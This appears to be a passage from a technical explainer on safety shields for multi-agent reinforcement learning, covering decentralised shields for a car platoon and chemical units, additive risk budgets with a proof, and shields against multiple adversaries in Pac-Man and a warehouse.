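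The main example is a line of cars on a road. The environment controls the front car, and a separate agent controls each of the others. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, keep its speed or accelerate. It observes only its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. This distance must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. After a crash, both cars stop.

Most cars in the line can't be shielded independently. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and once damaged, it can't keep a safe distance from the car in front. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let each car assume that the car behind won't hit it. The shield of the car behind guarantees this.

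To keep the argument from being circular, they number the agents from the back of the line to the front. Each agent may rely only on the guarantees of agents with lower numbers, so the last car in the line relies on no other agent. Without such an order, two drones at a crossing could each assume that the other will prevent a collision. Both shields would then let their drones enter, and the drones would collide (own example).

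Each shield must also treat a situation as unsafe if anything the agent can't observe could make it unsafe. In an example from the paper, two agents each choose between staying and moving, and the result is unsafe only if both move. An agent that doesn't see the other's choice must treat moving as unsafe, because the other might move too.

Each car controls only its own acceleration, so one car's shield can't block another car's actions. If every shield allows at least one acceleration, the cars have a jointly allowed combination (own derivation). The three shields of a single drone lack this advantage because they all filter the same action.

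Computing separate shields is much faster than computing a central one. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum distance from 200 to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For ten cars and a maximum distance of 200 metres, they computed one shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for all nine agents.

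In a second example, ten chemical production units supply one another and two consumers. The original requirement is that no tank overflows and that the two tanks supplying the consumers never run empty. One of these two tanks can't meet this requirement on its own, because its outside supplier is too slow for the possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it won't run empty, and the shields then took less than a second to compute. They chose all such guarantees by hand and call finding them "an art".

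Absolute safety also worsens performance here. The agents are scored on the total distance between the cars, and lower is better. The best shielded agents scored 26,435, while the best unshielded ones scored 16,854 by driving very close together, at some risk of a crash. A shield with a small risk budget might recover part of this difference.

### When an assumption can fail

In a probabilistic version, an agent keeps its promise only with high probability, so the calculation has to include the cases where it doesn't. The budgets still add up under the following condition. Number the agents as before, and suppose that shield i ensures, whatever the other agents do, that

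P(agent i breaks its promise while all lower-numbered agents have kept theirs) ≤ e_i.

Then

P(at least one agent breaks its promise) ≤ e_1 + … + e_n.

To prove this, we take any run with a broken promise and find the first step at which one breaks. If several agents break theirs at that step, we choose the lowest-numbered one. All lower-numbered agents have kept their promises through that step, so the condition for the chosen agent covers this run. The union bound over the agents completes the proof (own derivation).

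The designer can compute each e_i by solving a stochastic game between agent i and everything it doesn't control. The game ends without a loss for agent i as soon as a lower-numbered agent breaks its promise, because the lower-numbered agent's budget already covers the failure.

An agent's total risk can exceed its own budget. The agent can break its promise through the risk its own shield allows or because an assumption has failed, so agent i's total risk can be as high as e_1 + … + e_i. If each of the nine controlled cars has a budget of 0.1%, the probability that any promise is broken is at most 0.9%. The bound for the controlled car nearest the front alone is also 0.9%. Adding up the nine cars' individual bounds gives 0.1% + 0.2% + … + 0.9% = 4.5%, which is higher than the joint bound of 0.9% because it counts a failure of the last car nine times (own calculation).

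The bound limits how often something goes wrong but not how severe the consequences are. Once a car has crashed, the shields that relied on it no longer guarantee anything, and the first crash may lead to a pile-up. Each agent therefore needs a fallback for when an assumption fails, such as braking as gently as the distance ahead allows.

### One agent among several adversaries

The shields of Jansen and colleagues address a different case, in which one protected agent moves among several others it doesn't control, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man or other forklifts in a warehouse. Jansen and colleagues observe each of these adversaries in small training environments and record how often it makes each move, given its own position and the protected agent's approximate position. Their MDP then treats the adversaries' moves as random events with these frequencies, rather than as strategic choices.

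The model has to track every agent's position and whose turn it is. With 100 positions, a model with four ghosts has 50 billion states, while four models with one ghost each have 80,000 in total (own calculation). Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk from each adversary separately. They treat crashes with different adversaries as independent, so combining the risks by inclusion–exclusion gives the product formula. They compose the final shield from the separate shields.

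They don't state a joint bound for the result, and the combined figure can be too low. As in the earlier example with two actions, the minimal risks for different adversaries may require different policies. Suppose two ghosts enter a corridor from opposite ends. Pac-Man could escape either ghost with certainty by running away from it, so both separate risks and the combined figure are zero, even though Pac-Man is certain to be caught (own example).

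More generally, if each adversary's moves depend only on its own position and the agent's, the combined figure never exceeds the true minimal joint risk. The adversaries then move independently after each action, so the probability of surviving the next move is the product of the probabilities of surviving each adversary's move. Each separate calculation uses the action that is safest against one adversary, but the agent has to choose one action against all of them (own derivation). These underestimates and the short horizon may both have contributed to Pac-Man's losses against several ghosts, but the experiments don't distinguish between the two causes.

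The shields nevertheless helped in the warehouse, where a forklift had to deliver packages without meeting another forklift in a narrow corridor. Without a shield, the first forklift completed 16% of its training runs. With a shield at the two, four or eight crossings closest to the exit, it completed 31%, 59% and 71% respectively.

A designer who needs a joint bound can instead treat a crash with each adversary as a separate safety property and use component shields that keep fixed risk budgets and share a fallback. The additive theorem then applies, whether or not the crashes are independent.
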